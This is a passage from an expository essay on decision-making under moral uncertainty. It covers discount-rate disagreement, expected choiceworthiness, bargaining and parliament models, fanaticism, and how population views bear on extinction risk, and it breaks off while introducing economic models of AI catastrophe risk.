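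Vᵢ = Uᵢ + e^(−δᵢ) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ Vⱼ′

Uᵢ is this year's well-being under view i, pᵢⱼ is the chance of holding view j next year, and Vⱼ′ is the value of the future from next year on under view j. The planners' preferences are time-consistent even though their views can change, because anything that improves the future under every view they may come to hold also raises Vᵢ today.

If planners expected to change their views just once every 40 years on average, the range of carbon costs they recommended shrank almost fivefold. Millner also proves that all such planners agree on the discount rate for the very distant future, even if they disagree about every ethical parameter.

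Planners with different time preferences can agree on a long-run discount rate if each might later adopt the other's view. Suppose two planners have δs of 0.1% and 1.5%, share a utility function and each have a 1-in-40 chance every year of switching to the other's δ. If neither could switch, a unit of well-being in year 100 would be worth 0.90 to the first and 0.22 to the second. With switching, it is worth 0.55 and 0.42. After a century, each planner is almost equally likely to hold either view, so their starting views matter little, and both end up discounting the far future at about 0.70% a year. If the yearly chance of switching were 1 in 400, that long-run rate would be 0.31%.

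With a switch expected every 40 years, the patient planner values humanity's whole future at 157 years of present well-being, down from 1,000, and the impatient planner values it at 123, up from 67. The two now nearly agree about the loss from extinction, but mostly because the patient planner's valuation has fallen by over four-fifths.

Jaakkola and Millner note that making planners less dogmatic can cause their recommendations to diverge if they initially recommend the same carbon cost for different reasons. This could happen with the philosophers and economists whose different δs and ηs gave almost the same carbon cost.

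A planner who is confident in a δ of 0.1% can also ask why a possible change of mind should matter. It makes sense to take the change into account if it would come from better arguments, but the planner should want to guard against it if it would come from fashion or political pressure. The switching probabilities measure how likely a planner is to adopt a view, which can differ greatly from how likely the view is to be right. A planner who thinks 1.5% may be the correct δ already has a reason to give it some weight today, however unlikely they are to adopt it later.

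## How are rival moral theories weighed by credence?

A planner who thinks a δ of 1.5% might be correct is morally uncertain, and philosophers have proposed several general rules for acting under such uncertainty. The rules use credences, the degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that a person gives each moral theory.

### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the best-known rule. Each theory gives every option a choiceworthiness, a number that measures the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. The decision-maker averages these numbers, weighting each theory by its credence, and picks the option with the highest result:

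EC(A) = Σ pᵢ CWᵢ(A)

Here pᵢ is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory.

In one of their examples, a doctor called Susan has a single vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of well-being or Charlotte 100. Splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan is sure that she should maximize total well-being, but she has a credence of 0.5 that only human well-being counts and 0.5 that chimpanzee well-being counts equally.

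| Option | Only humans count (0.5) | Chimpanzees count equally (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so Susan knows it isn't the best option. But each alternative has an even chance of being seriously wrong.

The main argument for the rule is that people already handle other kinds of uncertainty this way. Moral truths, if there are any, don't hold by chance, but neither do mathematical ones. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th digit of π can still reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7. People may also be unable to tell whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. Someone who wonders whether eating chicken is wrong may be unsure what chickens experience or which experiences matter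 morally, and it would be odd if they had to find out which before deciding how cautious to be. This second point applies to discounting, where many economists' answers probably mix forecasts with ethics.

### The case against hedging

The philosophers Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman deny that moral uncertainty should guide action. On their view, what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, whatever the person believes. If chimpanzees count as much as humans, Susan ought to give Charlotte the whole vial.

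Weatherson objects that people who hedge have the wrong motive. He argues that a good person helps others because they are suffering, while someone who calculates the risk of wrongdoing cares about rightness as such, which he considers a kind of fetishism. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both suffering and rightness. They also point out that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly, which requires weighing one possible vice against another.

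Harman argues that moral ignorance doesn't excuse wrongdoing, because people who believe that a wrong act is right don't care enough about whatever makes it wrong. This is plausible for someone who never questioned a monstrous belief, but much less so for Susan, who has considered all the evidence she could get and still can't tell what is right.

Weighing theories by credence may also lead to a regress. If Susan can doubt her moral theories, she can doubt the rule for handling those doubts, and then the rule for handling doubts about the rule. MacAskill and colleagues reply that human beings can't be uncertain at infinitely many levels, and that every account of rational choice has the same difficulty. That removes the infinite regress, but people still disagree about which rule to use at the second level.

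Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, defends hedging in another way, on the grounds that rational people act in line with their own beliefs about what is worth doing. Someone whose beliefs are divided therefore has to take the division into account. I see no conflict between this and part of Weatherson and Harman's view.

A choice can be reasonable given someone's credences and still be wrong, and a government that doesn't know the correct δ can't follow the advice to use it.

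### Following the most probable theory

The simplest alternative to averaging is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. This rule doesn't require comparing the units of different theories, but it takes no account of how much is at stake. If Susan's credence in the humans-only view rose to 0.51, she would have to give Anne the whole vial, despite a credence of 0.49 that this is seriously wrong.

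The result also depends on how finely we divide the theories. Someone who treated the shares of answers in Drupp and colleagues' survey as credences would set δ at zero, the most common answer, even though three-quarters of their credence would be on positive values. If they first grouped the answers into "zero" and "positive", the positive group would have the most credence.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, count two theories as one only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a choice on which the theories differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that this can lead someone to act on a very improbable theory. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If the 0.98 is divided equally among 98 slightly different versions, each gets 0.01 and utilitarianism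 becomes the favourite.

Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem. For a simple choice between a cost now and a benefit later, this means using the median δ. But Susan could never split the drug under this rule, because neither of her theories ranks that option first.

### Giving every theory an equal say

Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling each theory's values so that every theory's best option has the same value, and so does every theory's worst. When the rescaling covers all possible options, it gives great weight to theories that sort acts into only two groups. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying and 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Lockhart's method makes a single lie as bad as that outcome, so this person couldn't lie to a murderer to save their family.

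For theories with no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance. They subtract a theory's average choiceworthiness from each option's value and divide by the standard deviation, then average the results across theories, weighted by credence. They measure a theory's influence by its distance from a theory on which all options are equally good. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal standard deviations have equal influence. Susan's decision barely changes because her two theories already have similar standard deviations, 23.3 and 23.1.

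The variance depends on which options the decision-maker includes. Splitting one option into two nearly identical ones would change it, so MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size, and the parts of a split option share its size. They also lean towards including only the options actually available. Removing an option that nobody would have chosen can then change which of the others comes out best, which they accept with some hesitation.

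### Bargains and parliaments

A paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research organization, considers a donor with a credence of 0.6 that global health is the best cause and 0.4 that helping future generations is. On each theory, a dollar does five times as much good in the favoured cause as in the other. Moving one percentage point of the budget to health raises expected choiceworthiness by 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, so the donor should give everything to health. Many people would find a 60–40 split more natural.

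Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored a bargaining rule that can produce this split. It imagines one negotiator for each theory, with bargaining power equal to the theory's credence, and selects the option that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here uᵢ is the option's value on theory i, and dᵢ is the value on that theory of the outcome if the talks fail. The rule needs no common unit, because multiplying one theory's values by a constant doesn't change which option is chosen.

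The bargaining between moral theories is imaginary, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities, including a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence. With that lottery, a negotiator who dislikes risk settles for less. In the Happier Lives Institute paper's example, the share for global health drops from 60% to about 50% when the negotiator for the theory favoring it is risk-averse, though the theory's credence is still 0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness to bargaining.

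The paper's own proposal is to give each theory a share of the donor's money in proportion to its credence, and to let the imagined owners of these shares trade. This works naturally for donations but is harder to apply to human survival, which nobody can divide into shares.

Nick Bostrom described the moral parliament in 2009 and developed the idea with Toby Ord. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates debate, trade votes and then decide. Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates would win every time. Bostrom therefore suggested that the delegates should act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, which gives the majority a reason to make concessions on issues that matter less to it. However, nobody can calculate what imaginary delegates would agree to, so two modellers with the same credences could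 report different outcomes, and neither could show that the other was mistaken.

### Finding a common unit

Expected choiceworthiness needs a common unit, and moral theories don't usually supply one. A theory that ranks options and gambles determines how large one difference in value is compared with another, but multiplying all its values by ten leaves its rankings unchanged.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who might give money to a malaria charity or to relatives. An impartial theory, with a credence of 0.4, assigns these options values of 1,000 and 10. A family-centred theory, with a credence of 0.6, assigns them 40 and 60. Weighted by credence, the charity scores higher, by 424 to 40. Dividing the impartial theory's values by 100 leaves its ranking unchanged, but the relatives then score higher, by 36 to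 28.

One solution is to match theories where their content overlaps. Susan's two theories agree about human well-being, which gives them a common unit. This works well when theories differ on a single issue, but less well when they differ throughout. Suppose a utilitarian values a life by its length in years and a prioritarian by the square root of its length. Giving a 16-year-old nine more years adds 9 units for the utilitarian and 1 for the prioritarian. Giving a 64-year-old nine more years adds 9 units for the utilitarian and about 0.54 for the prioritarian. A prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units if we match the theories on the younger person, and about 16.5 if we match them on the older one.

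Tarsney matches whole categories of reasons, such as reasons to promote pleasure or knowledge, across theories. MacAskill and colleagues test this with a person who is unsure which of three theories is right. One values pleasure and knowledge equally, another values knowledge and beauty equally, and the third values beauty twice as much as pleasure. No single scale can keep all three values constant across these theories. Tarsney answers that the person needs some belief that explains why a value counts for more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this assumes the comparisons that sceptics doubt.

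Another solution is to compare theories by structure, equalizing the range or variance of the values they assign. This nearly always gives an answer, but it ignores what the theories are about. Consider three possible worlds: an empty one, one with 100 people, and one with 100 people and 800 animals. If only humans count, the worlds' values are 0, 100 and 100. If each animal counts half as much as a person, they are 0, 100 and 500. Equalizing the ranges divides the second theory's values by five relative to the first, so someone who came to believe that animals count would have to conclude that people matter only a fifth as much as they had thought.

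MacAskill and colleagues favour a universal scale, on which choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass. It makes sense to suppose that everything in the universe could have been twice as massive, with all the ratios unchanged. In the same way, two theories could agree on every ranking but differ in how much everything matters. Their example is Sophie, who used to give extra weight to her family and friends but now thinks that everyone counts equally. She might have decided that her family never deserved the extra weight, or that strangers deserve it too. Her rankings would be the same either way, but more would be at stake in the second case.

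A universal scale would make comparisons between moral theories meaningful, but people would still need a way to measure them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing credence among versions of a theory with different stakes. The average then depends on how a person divides their credence, and they have little besides intuition to guide that choice.

The philosopher John Broome doubts that we can compare most moral theories at all. For example, the average and total views of population agree on the value of one person's well-being only at a particular population size. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights. This shows that some comparisons make sense, but Broome's doubt is about most of them, and MacAskill and colleagues still use variance normalization where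 comparison fails.

Makins proposes to avoid the problem by asking how much the decision-maker would want each option if a given theory were true. A person's desires can provide a single scale even if the theories don't. For public policy, however, it is unclear whose desires should count. Two officials with identical credences could justifiably choose different policies because one cares more about morality.

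### Fanaticism

When theories share a scale, a theory with a tiny credence can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the room on the right, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the room on the left.

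| Room | Utilitarian theory (0.99) | Duty-based theory (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, even though a theory with a credence of 0.99 favors going left. Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the greatest degree their definition allows. But the robot's choice also depends on the scale of the duty-based values. If they were a thousand times smaller, the scores would be −1.09 for left and −1.99 for right, and the robot would go left.

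Szabo and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, or with a trimmed average that leaves out the most extreme valuations. The median has the same fault as following the most probable theory. If Susan had a credence of 0.51 in the humans-only view, the median would lead her to give Anne the whole vial. A trimmed average that drops 5% of the credence at each end would leave out a theory with a credence of 0.04, however terrible the outcome would be under that theory, but would include it at 0.06.

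MacAskill and colleagues accept that fanaticism is worrying, but regard it as a problem for expected values in general. For example, before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the remote possibility that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Its remoteness didn't make the destruction of the planet any less bad. The arithmetic is the same for moral theories, but the physicists could reduce their uncertainty by calculation, and the stakes were counted in human lives on every hypothesis. With moral theories, there may be no calculation that could lower the credence, and the size of the stakes depends on a disputed choice of scale.

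### Uncertainty about time preference

The same problem of scale arises for δ. Greaves writes the standard measure of a future's value as

V = ∫ Δ(t) N(t) u(c(t)) dt

N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, u(c(t)) is each person's well-being at their level of consumption, and Δ(t) is the importance of well-being at that time relative to other times. Because Δ(t) is only relative, we can multiply it by any constant without changing the theory. To average two theories of time preference, we have to choose a constant for each.

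The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a planner has a credence of 0.5 in a δ of 1% and 0.5 in a δ of 7%. Write kᵢ for the constant that sets the scale of theory i, so that a unit of well-being in year t is worth kᵢe^(−δᵢt). Its expected value is

W(t) = Σ pᵢ kᵢ e^(−δᵢt)

and the effective rate over 100 years is

R = −(1/100) ln [W(100) / W(0)]

If well-being today has the same value under both theories, both constants are 1. If well-being in year 100 has the same value under both, kᵢ must be proportional to e^(100δᵢ). If the whole future has the same value under both, kᵢ must be proportional to δᵢ, because one unit of well-being a year forever is worth kᵢ/δᵢ in total.

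| What the theories value equally | k for 1% : k for 7% | Share of today's weight on the 7% theory | Value today of one unit in year 100 | 100-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being today | 1 : 1 | 50% | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| Well-being in year 100 | 1 : 403 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 6.3% |
| The whole future | 1 : 7 | 87.5% | 0.047 | 3.1% |

The rates of 1.7% and 6.3% match those from Weitzman's and Gollier's averages. Gamma discounting, applied to opinions about δ, is therefore a form of expected choiceworthiness in which each economist's opinion gets equal credence and all the theories agree about well-being today. When η is 1, the whole-future scale gives the same weights as the market bargain between patient and impatient people.

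Credences and scales affect the result only through their product, pᵢkᵢ. A planner with equal credences using the whole-future scale discounts exactly like one using the present-day scale with a credence of 0.125 in the 1% theory. A modeller who reports credences without a scale therefore hasn't given enough information to determine the rate. If the scale stays fixed, the rate still falls towards 1% as benefits get later. With equal credences, the 1% theory supplies half of the expected value immediately on the present-day scale, after 32 years on the whole-future scale and after 100 years on the year-100 scale.

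Matching by shared content seems to favour the present-day scale if both theories agree about the people alive now, but they may not. A planner who lowers δ from 7% to 1% is in much the same position as Sophie. They may have decided that future people matter more than they used to think, or that present people matter less, and only the first change keeps the value of present well-being the same. A planner who matches the theories again at each new "today" will also run into the reversals that affected groups with fixed weights. Keeping to one calendar date avoids them.

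Equalizing the variance gives another answer. If each option provides one unit of well-being at a single date, and the dates are spread evenly over the next 100 years, the 100-year rate is 1.6%. If the dates are spread over 1,000 years, it is 2.2%. Adding options for the distant future therefore changes how much the planner values a benefit in year 100.

The whole-future scale especially disadvantages theories with a δ of zero, which was the economists' most common answer. If such a theory gives any positive value to a year of well-being, an endless future has infinite value, so matching it to a finite total requires setting the theory's k to zero. The theory then has no influence, whatever its credence. A finite horizon helps only a little. If a planner divides their credence equally between a δ of zero and one of 7%, the zero-discount theory contributes 1.4% of the weight on well-being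 today with a horizon of 1,000 years, and 0.0014% with a horizon of a million.

The present-day scale has the opposite problem. If the horizon is infinite, any positive credence in a δ of zero makes the expected value of humanity's future infinite. Even if every δ is above zero, a theory with a small credence can dominate the expected value. Suppose a planner has a credence of 0.99 in a δ of 1.5% and 0.01 in a δ of 0.01%. Under the 1/δ formula, the future is worth 67 years of present well-being on the first theory and 10,000 on the second. The expected value is 166 years, and 60% of it comes from the second theory.

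To weigh two theories that disagree about η, the planner has to choose an income at which an extra pound counts equally on both. Suppose one theory sets η at 0.5 and the other at 3.5, and we match them at today's average income. For someone with a tenth of that income, an extra pound does about 3 times as much good on the first theory and over 3,000 times as much on the second. Even a credence of 0.01 in the higher η would then account for about nine-tenths of the expected value of helping that person. For someone with ten times the average income, an extra pound does a thousand times as much good on the lower η as on the higher one, so the lower η dominates instead.

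## Which population view wins when extinction is at stake?

If humanity dies out, the total view counts every life that would have followed as a loss, while person-affecting views count none of them. Greaves and Ord asked what someone should do if they give some credence to each view and maximize expected moral value, the term for expected choiceworthiness when the theories are about which outcomes are better. They found that as the number of possible lives grows, the total view or another critical-level view eventually determines the choice at any credence above zero, even if all the person's other theories favour the opposite choice.

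### Why large numbers favour the total view

In their extinction case, a risky act makes the present generation slightly better off but adds a small probability, p, that no later generation will exist. Write N for the number of future people, w for their average well-being and S for the total amount that present people gain from the risky act. The total view favours safety by

pNw − S

A person-affecting view ignores the future people and favours the risky act by S, however large N is. Other rivals have limits too. Variable-value views, for instance, multiply average well-being by a factor that rises with population but levels off, so that extra people eventually add almost nothing. Let Bᵢ be the most by which rival i can favour the risky act, measured on the same scale as the total view. With a credence of c in the total view and cᵢ in each rival, safety has the higher expected moral value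 if

c(pNw − S) > Σ cᵢBᵢ

The left side grows without limit as N increases, while the right side stays fixed. Lowering c, or changing the scale, only changes how large N has to be.

The total view can also win because less is at stake on rival views as the population grows. Suppose someone could add a person with a well-being of 10 to a population that averages 50. The total view counts this as a gain of 10, while the average view counts it as a loss that shrinks as the population grows. Suppose also that we have 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and that one unit of average well-being counts as much as ten units of total well-being. The addition is then clearly bad in a population of nine, but it has positive expected moral value once the population passes about 4,000. Variable-value theorists wanted the reverse, a view that resembles the total view in small populations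 and the average view in large ones.

This argument requires the scale to stay fixed as the population grows. If the person instead rescaled the two views at each population size, so that giving everyone one more unit always counted equally on both, the average view's loss would stay near 40. The person would then need a credence of at least about 80% in the total view to favor the addition.

### The extinction case in numbers

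Greaves and Ord use an example with the total view and one person-affecting rival to test whether real populations are large enough. They match the views by content, so that a unit of well-being for someone already alive counts equally on both. In the example, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century, each living for 100 years. The present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if it gives up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being.

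A million years is 10,000 centuries, so 70 trillion future lives are at stake. If all lives are equally good, cutting the risk is worth 700 million lives on the total view, and the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million. The total view therefore favours safety by 693 million lives, while the person-affecting view favours the risky act by 7 million. The total view's margin is 99 times larger, so safety wins if the credence in the total view is more than about 1% of the credence in its rival.

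In this model, present people live out their lives even if extinction follows. Dropping that assumption changes little. If each of them lost half a lifetime to extinction, cutting the risk would save them the equivalent of 35,000 lives, or 0.5% of what they give up.

If the future lasts n centuries and sacrificing a fraction s of well-being reduces extinction risk by p, justifying the sacrifice requires a credence of s/(pn) in the total view. The table changes one assumption at a time.

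| Change to the example | Total view's stake ÷ rival's stake | Credence needed in the total view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1% |
| Future of 100,000 years | 9 | 10% |
| Future of 10,000 years | 0 | Total view is indifferent |
| Future of a billion years | 99,999 | 0.001% |
| Sacrifice of 1% | 9 | 10% |
| Sacrifice of 10% | 0 | Total view is indifferent |
| Risk cut by 1 in a million | 9 | 10% |

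Greaves and Ord consider a million years a conservative estimate of the expected length of humanity's future. The average mammal species lasts one to two million years, and even a small chance of a far longer future raises the expected length considerably.

They also don't discount the future, which matters at least as much as the population view here. With a δ of 0.1%, a million-year future is worth only about 1,000 years of present well-being. Cutting the risk is then worth a tenth of the sacrifice, so even someone certain of the total view would choose the risky act. Treating the 0.1% as a yearly chance of extinction, as Stern did, gives the same result, because the expected future is then 1,000 years. Under the total view, the benefit of cutting the risk equals the sacrifice at a δ of about 0.01%.

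A planner who is also unsure about δ can still favour safety. If all the theories agree about the value of well-being today, a credence slightly above 1% in the total view and a δ of zero together is enough, much as the lowest discount rate comes to dominate in gamma discounting.

The gap between the two views' stakes is far larger for settling other planets. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 settlements, each lasting 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To make this possible, present people give up 10% of their quality of life for a century. The total view's stake is then 100 million times the person-affecting view's. With only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each, it is still about 49 times as large, and a credence of 2% in the total view would be enough to favor settlement.

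### Equalizing the stakes

All these figures depend on matching the views by content. Greaves and Ord report that when structural methods set the scales instead, the total view wins only on some versions and in more complicated circumstances. They leave out the calculations, but their example shows how unstable the answer becomes.

Equalizing the range of values that each view assigns to the safe and risky acts gives the two views equal stakes, so the view with more credence wins, however many people might live in the future.

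If we add a third policy that nobody would choose, which lowers present people's well-being by 10% and achieves nothing, the difference in value between safety and risk is about half of the total view's range but only 1% of the person-affecting view's range. A 2% credence in the total view is now enough for safety to win.

If the third policy is instead to let humanity die out after the present generation, at no cost to anyone alive, the total view's range expands to 70 trillion lives. A 1-in-100,000 change in risk is a tiny fraction of that range, so safety wins only if credence in the total view is above 99.999%. The credence needed for safety to win can therefore be 50%, 2% or 99.999%, depending on which unwanted option the modeller includes.

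### How critical levels merge

The total view is a critical-level view with the level set at zero. Someone who gives credence to several critical levels ends up acting on a mixture of them. If two views have levels α₁ and α₂ and count a unit of well-being equally, their combined contribution, summed over everyone who ever lives, is

c₁ Σ(w − α₁) + c₂ Σ(w − α₂) = (c₁ + c₂) Σ(w − ᾱ)

where w is each person's well-being and

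ᾱ = (c₁α₁ + c₂α₂) / (c₁ + c₂)

The two views therefore behave like one critical-level view, with the credence-weighted average of their levels and the sum of their credences. In Greaves and Ord's example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of α have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with a critical level of α/5. This merged view wins in large populations, and it matches the total view only if its level is zero.

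A higher merged level weakens the case for safety. If the level is half of future people's average well-being, the combined credence needed for safety to win in the extinction example rises from 1% to 2%. At nine-tenths of the average, it rises to 10%. If the level is above the average, each future life counts as a loss, so the merged view prefers the risky act. That preference grows without limit and outweighs any view with bounded stakes that favours safety.

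Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to expect future people's welfare to be above the average of the plausible critical levels. Even if future lives are mediocre, someone would need quite uneven credences for an alternative to outweigh the total view. If future people would have a welfare level of 25, and the only alternative to the total view set its critical level at 30, someone would have to be more than five times as confident in the alternative as in the total view.

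### Views outside the argument

A rival view avoids being overpowered only if it favours the risky act by an amount that also grows without limit as the future population grows. Greaves and Ord mention a "Reverse Total View", which assigns every outcome the negative of its value on the total view, but nobody holds it. They doubt that any plausible view meets this condition, apart from critical-level views.

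Negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, seems to be a counterexample, because a larger future contains more suffering. Mogensen discusses it in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, among the views that bear on extinction. Suppose each future life contains 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and that the total view and negative utilitarianism count suffering equally. Each life is then a gain of 50 on the total view and a loss of 10 on the negative view. Once the future is large enough to make the present sacrifice negligible, the ratio of gain to loss stays at five to one however many people there are. Safety then wins if the credence in the total view is more than a fifth of the credence in negative utilitarianism, which is a much more demanding condition than "any credence above zero".

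Greaves and Ord also set aside incomplete views, which leave some outcomes unranked. Critical-range views, for example, treat some outcomes as incommensurable where the total view and critical-level views would rank them, as Thornley explains. One way to model such a view is to take a set of critical levels and rank one outcome above another only if it is better at every level in the set.

Suppose the levels run from 0 to 80 and future people would live at 60. The view doesn't settle whether their existence is good, because it is good on the levels below 60 and bad on the levels above 60. Now suppose we combine this view with the total view by averaging each level with zero, weighted by credence. With 10% credence in the total view, the merged levels run from 0 to 72. That range still includes 60, so the combined view doesn't settle whether extinction would be worse. It favours safety only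 if the credence in the total view exceeds 25%, however large the future is.

### The average view in a crowded universe

The average view may not be a rival at all. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider the background population, which consists of all the lives that a choice leaves unchanged. Suppose Z such lives have an average well-being of z, and a policy adds X people with an average of x. The overall average changes by

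X(x − z) / (X + Z)

If Z is much larger than X, the denominator hardly varies between policies, so the average view ranks them by X(x − z), as a critical-level view with its critical level at z would.

The background may well be large enough. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct, over 9,000 times the 70 trillion future people in the extinction example. Most of these animals probably died young, so their average well-being may be close to zero. If it is, the average view values the cut in risk at about 100 times the sacrifice, as the total view does, and so favours safety without any comparison of scales.

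The conclusion depends on what other life exists in the universe. If most lives belong to alien civilizations that flourish more than we ever will, human survival lowers average wellbeing, so the average view favours the risky act.

Some people would apply the average view only to lives that we can still affect, which excludes ancient mice and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas show that this makes people with the same values work against each other. In their example, an earlier decision-maker creates someone with a life worse than nothing to lower the average, so that a later decision-maker will create three happy people instead of one slightly happier person. Both decision-makers would have preferred the three happy people without the miserable one.

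Person-affecting views of the kind in the extinction example add up the well-being of the people who count, so a large background population doesn't change what they imply. They remain the main alternatives to the total view.

### The effective repugnant conclusion

Large populations also bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view ranks more than 900 billion people at a well-being of 1 above ten billion people at 90. Suppose someone has a credence of only 1% in the total view and 99% in the average view, with the two views scaled so that one extra unit of well-being for each of the ten billion people counts equally on both. The population at 1 then has the higher expected moral value once it exceeds about 89 trillion people. Doubt about the total view makes the required population about 100 times larger, but a large enough population at 1 always has the higher expected value.

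Greaves and Ord call this the effective repugnant conclusion because it concerns the ranking the person should act on rather than the ranking they believe. If the person gives some credence to critical-level views, only a weaker version follows, in which the people in the larger population must have welfare just above the merged level instead of just above zero. This makes little difference when the merged level is close to zero.

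They find the effective version somewhat easier to accept than the original. Someone might think the total view is probably wrong and still give it weight because far more is at stake if it is right. Structural matching doesn't generally help, since the imagined population can always be made larger. Equalizing the stakes between only the two populations would avoid the result, however.

### Does the result refute the method?

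Greaves and Ord accept that letting an improbable theory determine the verdict can discredit a method. Someone who is over 99.9999% sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad shouldn't do it just because they have a tiny credence that it is wonderful. Ordinary expected value reasoning has a similar problem when an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet. Yet few people would stop insuring their homes because of this problem, even if the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%.

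Greaves and Ord think the extinction case resembles insurance. They say that, given the state of the arguments, nobody should have a credence much below 1% in the total view and other critical-level views, and that most people already think extinction would be very bad. The effective repugnant conclusion is closer to the mugging, because it follows from any credence above zero and strikes many people as absurd. It may justify changing how the method handles extreme cases, but they doubt this would affect the extinction case.

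The comparison with insurance is weaker than it looks, because the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the total view is correct and the 1-in-100,000 reduction in risk is what saves humanity. At a credence of 1% in the total view, the probability of both is 1 in 10 million, so a rule that gives less weight to tiny probabilities might well change the conclusion. Their suggested minimum credence of 1% also only just meets the break-even point in their example, and a future a tenth as long would raise that point to 10%.

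Greaves and Ord think their results could be a reasonable basis for rejecting expected moral value. But they argue that excluding theories with infinite stakes wouldn't solve the problem, because it also arises with finite stakes and ordinary credences.

### Bargaining over extinction

One alternative to this method is the market approach, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. It models moral theories as traders, each with a share of a donor's money. In one of their cases, a donor is torn equally between the total view and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people seriously harms them. The total view favours funding fertility treatment and anti-natalism favours funding contraception, so splitting the money between the two would achieve nothing. Funding malaria nets is better than that outcome on both theories, so the trade puts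 all the money into nets.

The bargain needs no common unit, so multiplying the anti-natalist values by ten does not change it. Maximizing expected moral value would also have meant funding nets at first, but after the multiplication it would mean putting all the money into contraception.

The safe and risky acts can't be divided in this way, so if they are the only options, there is nothing to trade between the two views. For such choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest either a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals its credence, or taking the option most likely to win that lottery. They disagree among themselves about whether randomizing is acceptable. With a credence of 1% in the total view, safety would have a 1% chance of being chosen under the lottery and no chance under the alternative. Those chances would be the same whether the future held 70 trillion people or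 a thousand times as many, which is a serious drawback of avoiding fanaticism this way.

Bargaining over several decisions at once can change the answer further. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case, from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, of someone with equal credence in the total view and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to give $1 million to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people, and also whether to kill one person or let two die. If she considers the donation alone, bargaining splits the money equally between the two causes. If she considers both decisions together, the donation matters much more on the total view and the killing matters much more on common-sense morality. The bargain then gives all the money to reducing extinction risk, and she kills nobody. A modeller who studies extinction by itself can therefore reach a different answer from one who includes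 other policies, even with the same theories and credences.

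## What happens when AI catastrophe models are run on combined values?

Several recent models weigh the benefits of AI against the chance that it kills everyone. The main ones, discussed below, use a single discount rate and population view at a time or show a few side by side, but none averages over rival views. More models are appearing quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites several from autumn 2026 alone, on subjects such as development deadlines and cooperation against catastrophe. The published results often include enough detail for others to do the averaging.

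One formula covers many of the models. Suppose AI brings an immediate, one-off risk of extinction, and extinction has a value of zero. On view i, the future is worth Aᵢ if AI goes well and Bᵢ without AI. The highest extinction risk that view i accepts is then

xᵢ = 1 − Bᵢ/Aᵢ

A planner who gives each view a credence of pᵢ and maximizes expected choiceworthiness accepts a risk of up to

x = Σ pᵢAᵢxᵢ / Σ pᵢAᵢ

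The combined limit is an average of the separate limits, weighted by each view's credence times the value of success on that view. A view on which the future is enormous therefore pulls the combined limit towards its own limit, which may be cautious or reckless. Unless otherwise noted, the calculations below use this formula on a scale where well-being today counts equally on every view.

### When the discount rate cancels out

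Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a yearly extinction risk, h, for as long as it runs. The planner chooses the number of years, T. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Expected welfare is

e^(−hT) × (N/δ) × u(c)

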